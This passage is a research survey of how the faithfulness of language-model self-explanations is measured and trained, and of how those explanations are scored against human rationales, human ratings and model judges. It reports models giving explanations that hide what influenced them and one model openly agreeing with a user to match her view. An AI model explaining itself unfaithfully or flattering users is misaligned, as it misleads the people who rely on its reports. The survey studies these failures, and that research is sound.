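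The experiment with borrowed explanations partly answers this objection. Explanations borrowed from other models were less useful than a model's own, so a model's own explanations contain something the borrowed ones lack. But the other models were explaining their own answers, not trying to explain the first model's, and they had no chance to study its habits. An outsider who had read a few hundred of the first model's earlier answers might well close the gap of two to four points. The comparison also excludes answers that no other model shared, because there was no explanation to borrow, and self-knowledge would be most valuable for those unusual answers.

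Wang suggests swapping the outcomes to see whether the reasons still follow the decision. For a language model, this would mean telling it that it had picked "park" when it had picked "air", much as experimenters once handed people the photograph they had rejected. If the model defended "park" just as readily, and observers could predict its later answers equally well from that defence, there would be little reason to trust its explanation for "air".

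Wang also wants researchers to state in advance what an explanation is supposed to get right. If the explanation is that someone refused a gamble because they dislike losses, the researcher should change which outcomes count as losses and see whether the choice changes. A general improvement in prediction would not show that dislike of losses, rather than some other reason, led to the refusal.

### Training models to explain themselves

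If researchers can measure how well an explanation matches a model's behaviour, they can train the model to improve the match. The main difficulty is that nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made approximate ones by blanking out each word of a text in turn:

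influence of a word = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the word)

Researchers trained two versions of an open model, Tulu-2, to explain an answer by naming the word in a text that most influenced it, blanking that word out, or replacing it with one that would change the answer. If the model labelled "I hate waking up early" as "negative", for example, the word might be "hate" and the replacement "love". An explanation passed if making the edit changed the model's answer. On short social media posts, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing one. Training on one type of explanation often improved the others, but only naming words improved reliably on new tasks. Most of the named words still failed, perhaps because a text often contains several words that support the same answer.

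In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for mentioning an inserted word if it had changed their answer and omitting it if it had not. Suppose a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to wanting to take credit, the model's explanation should mention the secrecy. After training, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

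The skill carried over to new datasets but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained on inserted words, scored only 0.18 when the influence was a user's suggested answer, and Qwen showed no transfer. Other copies of the models were trained only to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but their explanations often still stated that the word had no effect. Cheah and colleagues also caution that they identified the influential words before training, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers rather than in their explanations.

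Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, put the observer inside the training process. They added a cue to each question, such as a professor's opinion, and had a second model read the reasoning and predict what the answer would have been without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the reasoning failed, the model rewrote it to say openly that the cue had influenced the answer. The score was:

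√(share of influenced answers the observer detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

An observer that always predicted that the cue had influenced the answer would score zero, because it would never identify an answer the cue had not influenced. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets, and the improvement extended to cues not used in training. But when the question was changed in an ordinary way, such as by asking for the least of something instead of the most, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning.

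On one question, training made the model's explanation more faithful but did not improve its answer. A woman said she had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and suggested that this was not a big deal. Before training, the model agreed with her and did not mention her opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, but stated that it would adjust its response to match her view and agreed with her.

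In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to state general rules about which requests it would refuse, such as requests that encourage discrimination. They rewarded it more when the stated rule agreed with its actual responses. Gemini-2.5-Flash then used the rules to predict Llama's behaviour on 400 borderline requests. The rules made predictions slightly worse before training, with a normalised gain of −0.09, but the gain rose to 0.81 after training.

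Pres and colleagues also trained in the other direction, changing the behaviour to fit the rules. This cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful material from 15% to 0.5%, but the rules were no better for predicting behaviour, with a normalised gain of −0.29. The models also tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which are hard to break and useless for prediction, so the prompts and rewards had to be designed to prevent this.

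In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the influence or the type of request beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations, then edited the conversations to find its causes. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Models trained on many such cases became better at predicting whether a given edit would change their behaviour, including in new kinds of conversation. Training them to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often false.

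A yes-or-no question about one edit gives the model a possible cause to consider. To write an explanation, the model has to find the cause itself, and training has improved this ability least.

### Reasons for rejection

None of these studies tested a model's reasons for rejecting particular options. Most of the questions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were yes-or-no questions, and Hase and Potts reduced every question to two options. Pres and colleagues studied how models refuse requests rather than how they reject possible answers. Doi and colleagues came somewhat closer when they trained models to replace a word so that the label would change. For news articles, which had four possible topics, such an edit shows what the article would have needed for the model to choose the runner-up topic, though the model does not state this as a reason.

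The nearest result comes from a side experiment by Hase and Potts in which the cue counted against an option, such as a fake programmer's comment marking it as incorrect. Training raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect that the negative wording was part of the problem. Whatever the cause, a model trained to report why it chose an option may not report why it rejected another.

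A direct test would be easy to set up. One observer would see that the model picked "air" and its reason for picking it. A second observer would also see its reason against "roof", such as that the game stops when a frisbee lands there. Both would then predict how likely the model is to pick "roof" when the question is about a frisbee that nobody can reach. If the second observer did no better over many such questions, the reasons against the rejected options would not have improved predictions beyond what the reasons for the chosen one allowed. This test would work for single-word options, unlike one that adds a missing fact to an option's profile.

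## Scoring model explanations against human rationales

Comparing explanations with human rationales is the easiest way to score them in bulk because it takes only a formula, whereas testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour takes new questions and many more runs of the model. The comparison measures only how similar the two texts are, and several of the usual formulas measure that poorly.

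### One word out of nine

The simplest formulas count shared words. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the human rationale. Recall is the share of the human's words that also appear in the model's explanation. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ECQA's nine-word reason against "roof" is "A frisbee can be on a roof after play". Here is how three invented sentences score against it.

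| Model's reason | Words shared with the human reason | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "A frisbee cannot be on a roof after play" | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| "A frisbee can be in a tree after play" | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| "It lands up there only once the game is over" | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The sentence with "cannot" contradicts the human reason and gets the highest score. The one about the tree concerns a different option. The last sentence makes much the same point as the human reason but scores zero.

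BLEU, a measure that comes from machine translation, also looks at runs of words:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the model's n-word sequences that also occur in the human text, and B lowers the score of a text that is too short. For the "cannot" sentence, the four shares are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, which give a score of 0.66. Contradicting the human lowers the score more under BLEU, but the sentence about the game still scores zero.

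Real explanations have the same problem. One CommonsenseQA question asks how someone would feel after going for a run, and "falling down" is a wrong option. The human reason that Aggarwal and colleagues collected is "going for a run generally won't make one fall down". Their GPT-2 model generated "falling down is not a feeling", which is arguably the better reason, since runners sometimes fall. A separate program that searched a large collection of facts for reasons returned a sentence to the effect that falling down is "something that might happen as a consequence of going for a run".

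GPT-2's reason shares two words with the human reason, so its F1 is 0.25. The retrieved sentence isn't a reason against the option, but it shares five words with the human reason and scores 0.40.

### Comparing meanings

Other measures try to compare what the texts mean. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

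cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of their Euclidean lengths. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds of items.

BERTScore applies this word by word. It finds the closest match in the human text for each word of the model's text and averages the similarities to get precision, then does the reverse for recall. It can give credit for related words such as "game" and "play", so the sentence that scored zero would score much higher. But the contradiction would probably score well too, because "can" and "cannot" occur in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings. The program that retrieved the sentence about falling down ranked its candidates by cosine similarity.

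The scores are also hard to interpret. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations written by four language models with the human explanations in e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. After seeing four human examples, GPT-4o mini scored 0.05 on BLEU, 0.37 on ROUGE-1 (another count of shared words) and 0.89 on BERTScore.

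The same explanations might seem very poor to a reader who saw only their BLEU score and nearly perfect to one who saw only their BERTScore. Every BERTScore in the study, across four models, two datasets and two kinds of prompt, fell between 0.872 and 0.886. A score of 0.88 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the score for a bad explanation, such as one written for a different question.

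### Asking people which formula to trust

Aggarwal and colleagues chose their measure by checking several against human judgement. They paired each of 100 reasons generated by their model with a human reason for the same option, and had people decide whether the two meant the same thing. For each measure, they picked the cut-off that best reproduced those decisions.

To check the cut-offs, they took 200 more human reasons. A different annotator wrote a sentence with a similar meaning for 100 of them and one with a different meaning for the other 100. The table shows how well each measure separated the two groups.

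| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with human judgement | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-BERT | meaning, as scored by a network trained on human similarity ratings | 0.60 | 78.1 |
| METEOR | words, including stems and synonyms | 0.48 | 54.3 |
| SPICE | objects, their properties and their relations | 0.35 | 64.7 |
| CIDEr | runs of words, with rare ones counting for more | 0.31 | 35.3 |
| ROUGE | shared words and runs of words | 0.22 | 36.5 |

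STS-BERT clearly correlates best with human judgement. The researchers kept it and SPICE, describing them as the two measures that correlate best, though in these figures METEOR correlates better than SPICE. They had already dropped BLEU, which correlated worst.

Half the pairs were similar, so a program that called every pair similar would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7%. If the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way, only STS-BERT scored higher than that.

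Even STS-BERT may have been tested on easy cases. An annotator asked to write a sentence with a different meaning can write about another topic, and a measure can detect a change of topic even if it fails to detect a negation such as "cannot". A harder test would include reasons that mean the opposite of the human one and reasons for the wrong option.

### Matching reasons in pairs

A similarity score compares two sentences, but an explanation usually contains several reasons, which may come in any order. Aggarwal and colleagues handle this in four steps.

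1. They score the similarity of every model reason with every human reason.
2. They discard the pairs that score below the cut-off, which is 0.6 for STS-BERT.
3. They match the remaining reasons one to one, making as many pairs as possible.
4. They calculate precision as the share of the model's reasons that found a partner, recall as the share of the human reasons that did, and F1 from both.

ECQA has five reasons for the frisbee question, one for "air" and four against the other options. Suppose a model writes three reasons and two of them match human reasons. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/5 and its F1 is 0.50. The one-to-one rule stops a single vague sentence from counting as a match for several human reasons.

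GPT-2 scored 36.4% on this measure with STS-BERT, 32.2% with SPICE and 11.1% with CIDEr. The researchers had told it whether each option was right or wrong, so it only had to supply the reasons.

GPT-2 also wrote whole paragraphs, which scored 61.9 on STS-BERT. This score isn't comparable with the 36.4 for single reasons, which comes from counting matched reasons. The 61.9 is an average similarity between two paragraphs on the same question, which are bound to have a good deal in common. A simpler version of the paragraph model, which didn't generate separate reasons first, scored 62.5. That version also wrote the blanket dismissal of Sally's other options.

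### A separate score for rejected options

A single score for the whole explanation can hide the most important difference here, which is between reasons for right options and reasons against wrong ones. Pooling LLaMA 2 70B's results on Kawabata and Sugawara's test, for example, would give a score of about 60%, even though the model's scores on the two kinds of reasons differ by some 40 points.

Pooling, which lets any model reason match any human reason, can also credit a model for a reason it didn't give. For example, "A frisbee can be in a tree after play" scores 0.78 on shared words with the human reason against "roof". A model that wrote about the tree and left out the roof could therefore get credit for the roof. Each model reason should be compared only with the human reasons about the same option.

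A model can also raise its average by saying less. Suppose one model writes four fair reasons against the rejected options, each with a similarity of 0.5, and another writes one excellent reason that scores 0.9 and ignores the other three options. An average over the reasons that exist would favour the second model. A measure of coverage corrects for this:

coverage = rejected options with a specific reason / all rejected options

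A reason for rejecting an option is specific if it includes something about the option that counts against it, beyond a statement that it is wrong. "Skydive is an irrelevant answer" is not specific. In the example, the thorough model has a coverage of 100% and the other model has a coverage of 25%.

Suppose a model writes, "A frisbee in play flies from player to player. It can be in a park when nobody is playing, and it stays on a roof only after the game. The rest make no sense." The explanation contains specific reasons against "park" and "roof" but none against "outside" and "tree", so its coverage is 50%.

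Measuring coverage requires reading the explanation. ECQA's own paragraph on the frisbee names "outside" and "park", then adds that the "other options are possible only after play". That is a real reason against both "roof" and "tree", so coverage is 100%, but a program that searched for the names of the options would report 50%. A specific reason also counts towards coverage even if it is false.

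A fair report would give the similarity for the chosen option, the average similarity for the rejected options that received a reason, and the coverage. It should list these figures separately for questions the model got wrong, because those usually lack a human rationale for the model's choice.

### Highlighted words

Many studies avoid the problem of wording by asking people and a model to highlight the words in a text that justify a label, then comparing the highlights. This method mostly suits tasks in which a model labels a passage, since a short question has few words to highlight.

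*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two sentences, one about five children chasing a ball and the other about ten children playing. The human highlighted "five" and "ten", the words that contradict each other. GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten", for an F1 of 0.50. Llama-3-8B listed "children" and "playing", for an F1 of 0.

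F1 has a weakness here, because highlights can overlap by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula pₒ is the share of words on which the human and the model agree, counting words that neither highlighted, and pₑ is the share expected if each had highlighted the same number of words as they actually did, but at random. Suppose a text has 20 words, the human and the model each highlight four, and two of those coincide. F1 is 0.50, pₒ is 0.80, pₑ is 0.68 and κ is 0.38. Now suppose each highlights ten words and five coincide. F1 is still 0.50, but κ is 0 because random highlighting would be expected to produce the same agreement.

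Fayyaz and colleagues report F1 scores alongside a random baseline. On FEVER, a task of checking claims against evidence, words picked at random scored 33.9%, higher than Mistral-7B (26.2%), Llama-2-7B (20.9%) and Llama-3-8B (28.8%). The models were given the number of words to list but didn't always list that many, which may partly explain why they did worse than chance.

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses kappa instead of F1 to measure agreement. Models classified texts and marked the words that supported each label. Brandl and Eberle compared these marks with human ones and with the output of layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an answer back through the network to the input words. The models' marks were closer to the human ones than the propagation output was, and about as faithful.

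That result is more favourable than Fayyaz and colleagues' result. They compared models' own highlights with those from attention methods and gradient methods, which estimate how much a tiny change to each word would affect the answer. Before any extra training, a gradient or attention method came closest to the human highlights in five of nine combinations of open model and dataset, and the models' own highlights came closest in the other four. The task seems to matter, because all three open models' own highlights were closest when the task was to name the profession of medical staff from short biographies.

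### When random words matter more

A high score would be more interesting if it also showed that the explanation was faithful, meaning that the words the model listed as its reasons had produced its answer. To test for this, Fayyaz and colleagues masked those words and counted how often the answer changed. If an explanation is faithful, masking those words should change the answer often.

Their first attempt on e-SNLI failed because the models' answers did not depend on the words in the sentences. The open models were right only 31% to 38% of the time, about the same as guessing among the three labels. Llama-2 and Llama-3 called more than 80% of the pairs "entailment" (one sentence follows from the other). When the researchers masked every word of both sentences, neither Mistral-7B nor Llama-2-7B changed a single answer, so no list of words, however accurate, could have passed the test.

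*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) measured faithfulness only on the examples that a model classified correctly. Fayyaz and colleagues object that this can discard more than half of the data. It also doesn't remove a model's bias toward one label, because a model that always answers "entailment" classifies every real entailment correctly. Those examples stay in the data, and masking still won't change the answer.

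The researchers therefore trained the three open models on the task, which made them much more accurate, and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI answers that changed.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model listed | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Words with the largest gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
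| Words people highlighted | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking random words changed more answers than masking the words the model had given as its reasons. This may again be partly because models listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. But people identified the words that influenced the models' answers far better than the models did, even though the people were explaining the correct label and had never seen the models.

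A human rationale can be a good guide to what influences a model that has learned the task, but an explanation that resembles one isn't necessarily faithful. After Llama-3-8B was trained on e-SNLI, the match between its highlights and the human ones fell from 43.1% to 30.0%, while the share of answers that changed when the highlighted words were masked rose from 15.3% to 22.3%. On the medical biographies, the match stayed at about 60% after training, but the share of changed answers fell from 36.9% to 16.1%. The researchers suggest that the trained model could rely on other clues once the highlighted words were gone.

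These pairs of numbers are hard to compare because Fayyaz and colleagues asked each model to explain the correct label when measuring the match with people, but the label it had predicted when measuring faithfulness. Before training, Llama-3-8B got 62% of the e-SNLI examples wrong, so for most examples the two scores concern explanations of different answers.

### Guessing what a person would highlight

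Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, suggest why models' highlights can look both human and faithful. They had three small models sort 200 official food recalls by type of hazard and label 200 extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They then asked the models to quote the phrases most important to their answers.

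On both tasks, these phrases tended to match what people had marked. On the food recalls, where one or two words such as "salmonella" are enough to determine the answer, they also tended to match the words with the largest gradients. On the film reviews, where the evidence is spread through the text, how well they matched the human marks varied, and they did not correlate with the gradients or with attention.

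Masking the human highlights changed the models' answers about as effectively as masking the phrases the models had quoted. Randl and colleagues argue that whatever faithfulness the models' phrases have comes from imitating human assessment. A person and a model that both associate "salmonella" with bacteria will both rely on that word. The model may then cite the word because it affected the decision or because people usually cite it, and the score will be the same in both cases.

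Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the work to three tasks and to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They again concluded that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement but do not fully follow the model's decision process. They describe the quoted phrases as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

Both studies also asked the models for counterfactual edits that would change their own answers. In the 2024 study, Llama-3-8B managed this for 94% of the film reviews but only 29% of the food recalls. In one typical failure, it replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli". It changed the word a food expert would highlight, but salmonella and E. coli are both biological hazards, so the answer stayed the same.

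The remedy in *Mind the Gap* is to have the model write several varied edits and keep one that works. If each attempt succeeded independently 29% of the time, nine attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.29)⁹ = 0.95

On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method that estimates each word's influence by trying many combinations of words. Unlike a list of words that resembles a human rationale, the edit that is kept has passed a test of the model's behaviour.

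### Larger models, closer to people

Counterfactual edits allow a comparison in which the same text gets both a score for faithfulness and a score for resemblance to people. Kalyvas and colleagues, whose models edited film reviews and e-SNLI pairs, measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits after which the model really did change its answer. To measure resemblance they introduced another score:

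ESMP = edits inside the human highlights / all edits

The metric's name stands for evidence-supported modification precision. The metric measures only precision, not recall, because a model that edited every highlighted word would change more than it needed to. Very large edits, like some that Mayne and colleagues collected, reveal little about the model's decision.

Larger models did better on both flip rate and ESMP. Across all settings, the rank correlation with model size was 0.87 for flip rate and 0.78 for ESMP. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and ESMP rose from 0.33 to 0.50.

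A third of the smallest model's edits fell on words that people had highlighted, but almost none of the edits worked. When highlights are long, an edit can easily fall on a highlighted word by chance, and ESMP does not correct for that.

A different prompt could also raise the match with human rationales, without a larger model. It asked the model to list the words that had led to its answer and then edit only those. Compared with the plain prompt, this raised ESMP in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task but raised the flip rate in only 11. It lowered the flip rate every time for Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more. When Qwen2.5-32B edited film reviews, for example, its ESMP rose from 0.43 to 0.60 while its flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the explanations look more human without making them better accounts of the model's behaviour.

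### What a correlation between models can't show

These correlations compare averages for whole models, so they don't show that a user can trust a single explanation because it looks human.

A large model's explanations could be faithful more often and human-like more often than a small model's, even if the two qualities are unrelated within each model.

| | Faithful among the human-like | Faithful among the rest |
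|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Large model | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Both together | 51 of 90 (57%) | 39 of 110 (35%) |

Once a user knows which model wrote an explanation, how human it sounds doesn't help predict whether it is faithful. An explanation from the large model has an 80% chance of being faithful whether or not it sounds human. When all 200 explanations are pooled, human-like ones are more often faithful only because the model that is more human-like on average is also more faithful.

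Kalyvas and colleagues warn that their statistics describe aggregates, not individual cases. To learn about individual cases, they could sort one model's edits by ESMP and see whether those with higher scores flip the answer more often. But easy texts might produce that result. If a review's verdict depends on the word "dull", it is easy both to match the human and to flip the answer. Comparing several edits of the same review by the same model would be a better test.

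### Explanations as examples

Human and model explanations can also be compared by how much they help a classifier. Dhaini and colleagues added explanations to the text that a classifier reads. On e-SNLI, explanations from GPT-4o mini raised the average accuracy of four small classifiers by 19 percentage points compared with using no explanations, while human explanations raised it by about 29. On HealthFC, a set of health claims, the models' explanations helped more than the human ones.

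Similarity to human explanations was a poor guide to usefulness here. After GPT-4o mini saw human examples, its e-SNLI explanations became more similar to human ones on all three measures, but the gain in accuracy was 17 points instead of 19, a difference that could be noise. Human explanations may owe part of their large advantage to hinting at the label. The researchers told the language models not to do this, but the people who wrote the original explanations had no such instruction.

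In a later study, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) prompted four models with six solved questions before each new one. The solved questions came with explanations written by humans, by the model being tested, or by GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, or with no explanations. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Only two of the datasets have human explanations.

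| Task | None | Human | Model's own | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | – | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | – | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Judging causes | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | – | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Explanations written by another model helped most on five of the six tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the two tasks that allow a comparison with human explanations, almost nothing worked better than giving no explanations. Human explanations lowered accuracy slightly on ECQA and made almost no difference on e-SNLI.

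The models' own explanations did worst or joint worst on five of the tasks. However, the researchers chose examples that the model had originally got wrong, then had it explain the correct answer rather than the one it had given. The comparison is therefore between three sources of explanations for the same gold answers, and it doesn't quite test how well models explain their own choices.

Dhaini and colleagues also shuffled the human explanations so that they were attached to the wrong questions. Compared with correctly matched explanations, this lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on e-SNLI but raised it by 0.2 points on ECQA. In this setting, the models may have picked up the format of ECQA's explanations, or a reminder to consider every option, but they can't have been using the particular reasons why one option was better than another.

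Usefulness did not depend reliably on faithfulness either. The researchers scored the models' own explanations with two automatic tests of faithfulness and used the highest-scoring ones as examples. Accuracy rose by about one point on average under either test. On ECQA, the explanations that one test ranked lowest raised accuracy by 4.6 points, while those it ranked highest raised it by 2.2.

The two tests disagreed about roughly half of the explanations. Some disagreement was inevitable because one test always labels the top quarter of its scores as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. If the other test labeled half of the explanations as faithful and the two tests were unrelated, they would disagree half of the time. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) had already observed that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. A study that reports a link between human-like and faithful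 explanations may therefore get a different result with a different test.

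## Ratings of explanations by people and by language models

A formula that counts shared words gives "It lands up there only once the game is over" a score of zero, but a person can see that it is a sensible reason to reject "roof". Many researchers therefore ask people to judge explanations, or save money by asking a language model. The judge can rate an explanation on several criteria, pick the better of two, or use it to answer a question. All three methods share a weakness, because a good explanation persuades its readers, including the judge.

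### Eight questions about each explanation

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 3,500 explanations. Half explain CommonsenseQA answers and come from CoS-E, ECQA and GPT-3.5. The other half concern Balanced COPA, a set of two-option questions about causes and results, and come from an older dataset, newly hired crowd workers and GPT-3.5. The researchers picked 28 raters from 700 applicants, and five of them rated each explanation on eight criteria.

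| Criterion | What the rater decided | Agreement among people | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | which answer the explanation justifies | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Overall | one to five stars | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Well-written | whether it is fluent and grammatical | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Related | whether it is relevant to the question | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Factual | whether its claims are generally true | 0.40 | 0.69 |
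| New information | how much it adds to the question and answers | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | whether it contains needless statements | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Contrastive | whether it clearly shows the difference between the answers | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. People agreed much more on whether an explanation was contrastive than on whether it was true, perhaps because contrast is easy to spot. Raters found a contrast in 96% of ECQA's explanations, but in 1% of CoS-E's and 1% of those GPT-3.5 wrote for CommonsenseQA.

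Raters can mark an explanation as contrastive even when the contrast is poor. In one question about why a woman woke up, the options were that she took sleeping pills or that her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5 chose the pills, explaining that they cause awakening directly while snoring causes it only indirectly. Raters marked this explanation as contrastive but false, and gave it one star.

Contrast also had little to do with the overall rating. GPT-3.5's explanations for CommonsenseQA averaged 3.20 stars and ECQA's averaged 3.05, although only ECQA's dealt with the other options. Raters called 97% of GPT-3.5's explanations well written, and 57% of ECQA's. When Brassard and colleagues trained a program to predict the stars from the other ratings, new information accounted for 58% of its predictive power and contrast for 4%.

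### A language model on the panel

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace some of the human raters. They treated the majority vote of all five people as the standard and measured how closely smaller panels matched it. Adding a model to a panel of two people raised the correlation by 0.019, to 0.83. The correlation was 0.89 for a panel of three people, and adding a model lowered it slightly. The researchers advise against replacing people with models.

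This test favours people, however, because the third person on the panel was also one of the five people whose votes set the standard. A fairer test would compare both panels with the votes of five other people.

Newer studies find that the reliability of language models as judges depends on the criterion. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares ratings by models and people of 24 explanations of software failures. The models agreed well with people on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped someone act on it, but less well on whether it was brief enough, a point on which people also disagreed with each other. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether extracts from human rights cases were enough to explain the outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly fair or worse, though this estimate is unreliable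 because it is based on only 30 documents.

Two models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) had three models rate how trustworthy self-explanations were. Ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.86, but Gemma3-27B's ratings had almost no relation to either. None of the three models' ratings correlated significantly with people's on any criterion. The highest correlation was 0.50 with p = 0.10, which implies only about a dozen data points. With so few, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

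### Choosing between GPT-3 and a person

Comparing two explanations is often easier than giving one a score. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers a question, its gold answer and two explanations, one from a dataset and one by GPT-3. The workers did not know which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and there were 250 pairs per dataset.

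GPT-3 received the gold answer and some sample explanations to imitate. Both the samples and a filter that picked the best of five attempts made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of judgements in favour of each side, and the rest were ties.

| How GPT-3's explanations were made | GPT-3 v CoS-E | GPT-3 v ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset's explanations | 44.8 v 20.3 | 34.4 v 52.7 |
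| Imitating the researchers' own explanations | 78.9 v 7.2 | 45.7 v 44.5 |
| Best of five, chosen by the filter | 93.5 v 2.9 | 70.1 v 19.9 |

So whether people preferred GPT-3 to ECQA depended on how much help GPT-3 had. In the last row, a filter model trained on people's judgements of which explanations were acceptable chose the best of GPT-3's five attempts, which was compared with a single human explanation. Agreement on the 70.1% result was only 0.05, so workers favoured GPT-3 overall but hardly agreed about particular pairs. On e-SNLI, people preferred the human explanations in all three versions.

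The comparison with ECQA has a more serious problem, because the workers could not see the wrong options. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid them to prevent arguments about whether the gold answer was right, but ECQA's annotators wrote for readers who knew the options. One question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, and ECQA's explanation begins "A cat can meow but cannot see the king." This makes little sense unless the reader knows that "see king" was an option. The researchers acknowledge that hiding the options may have biased the judgements against ECQA.

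The result is therefore little evidence about whether people or models explain rejections better. When Kawabata and Sugawara compared human and model reasons about particular options, they preferred the human one 35 times out of 50. The result also doesn't show that GPT-3 was explaining its own choices, because Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it could explain the gold answer about equally well when it had predicted a different one.

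Readers also preferred model-written text in a more recent study, *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025). It had 99 people compare articles about health claims, and they favoured the model's in 62% of judgements about which article included the necessary information. However, a preference doesn't show why readers chose one text over another. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) calls such comparisons opaque and argues for scoring separate qualities instead.

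### Helping a reader answer

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps people answer questions correctly. This differs from simulatability, where the reader tries to predict the model's answers. For example, reading that a frisbee in play spends much of its time in flight may help someone answer a question about shuttlecocks, while reading that "'air' was the last option" helps only with predicting the model.

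In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people answered a question, read an explanation by GPT-3 or one of two smaller models, and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. An explanation was "useful" if the answer went from wrong to right, "not useful" if the second answer was wrong, and "unsure" if both answers were right.

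On a set of yes-or-no questions, 18% of explanations were classed as useful, 35% as not useful and 47% as unsure. On science questions with four options, the figures were 15%, 55% and 30%. The researchers describe many of the "not useful" explanations as misleading, but that category also includes cases where people were wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

An explanation can be useful without being correct. To explain the answer to a question about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, GPT-3 or one of the other models wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement took place in the twentieth century, but a reader who believed the explanation would still correctly answer yes, and the researchers list it as useful.

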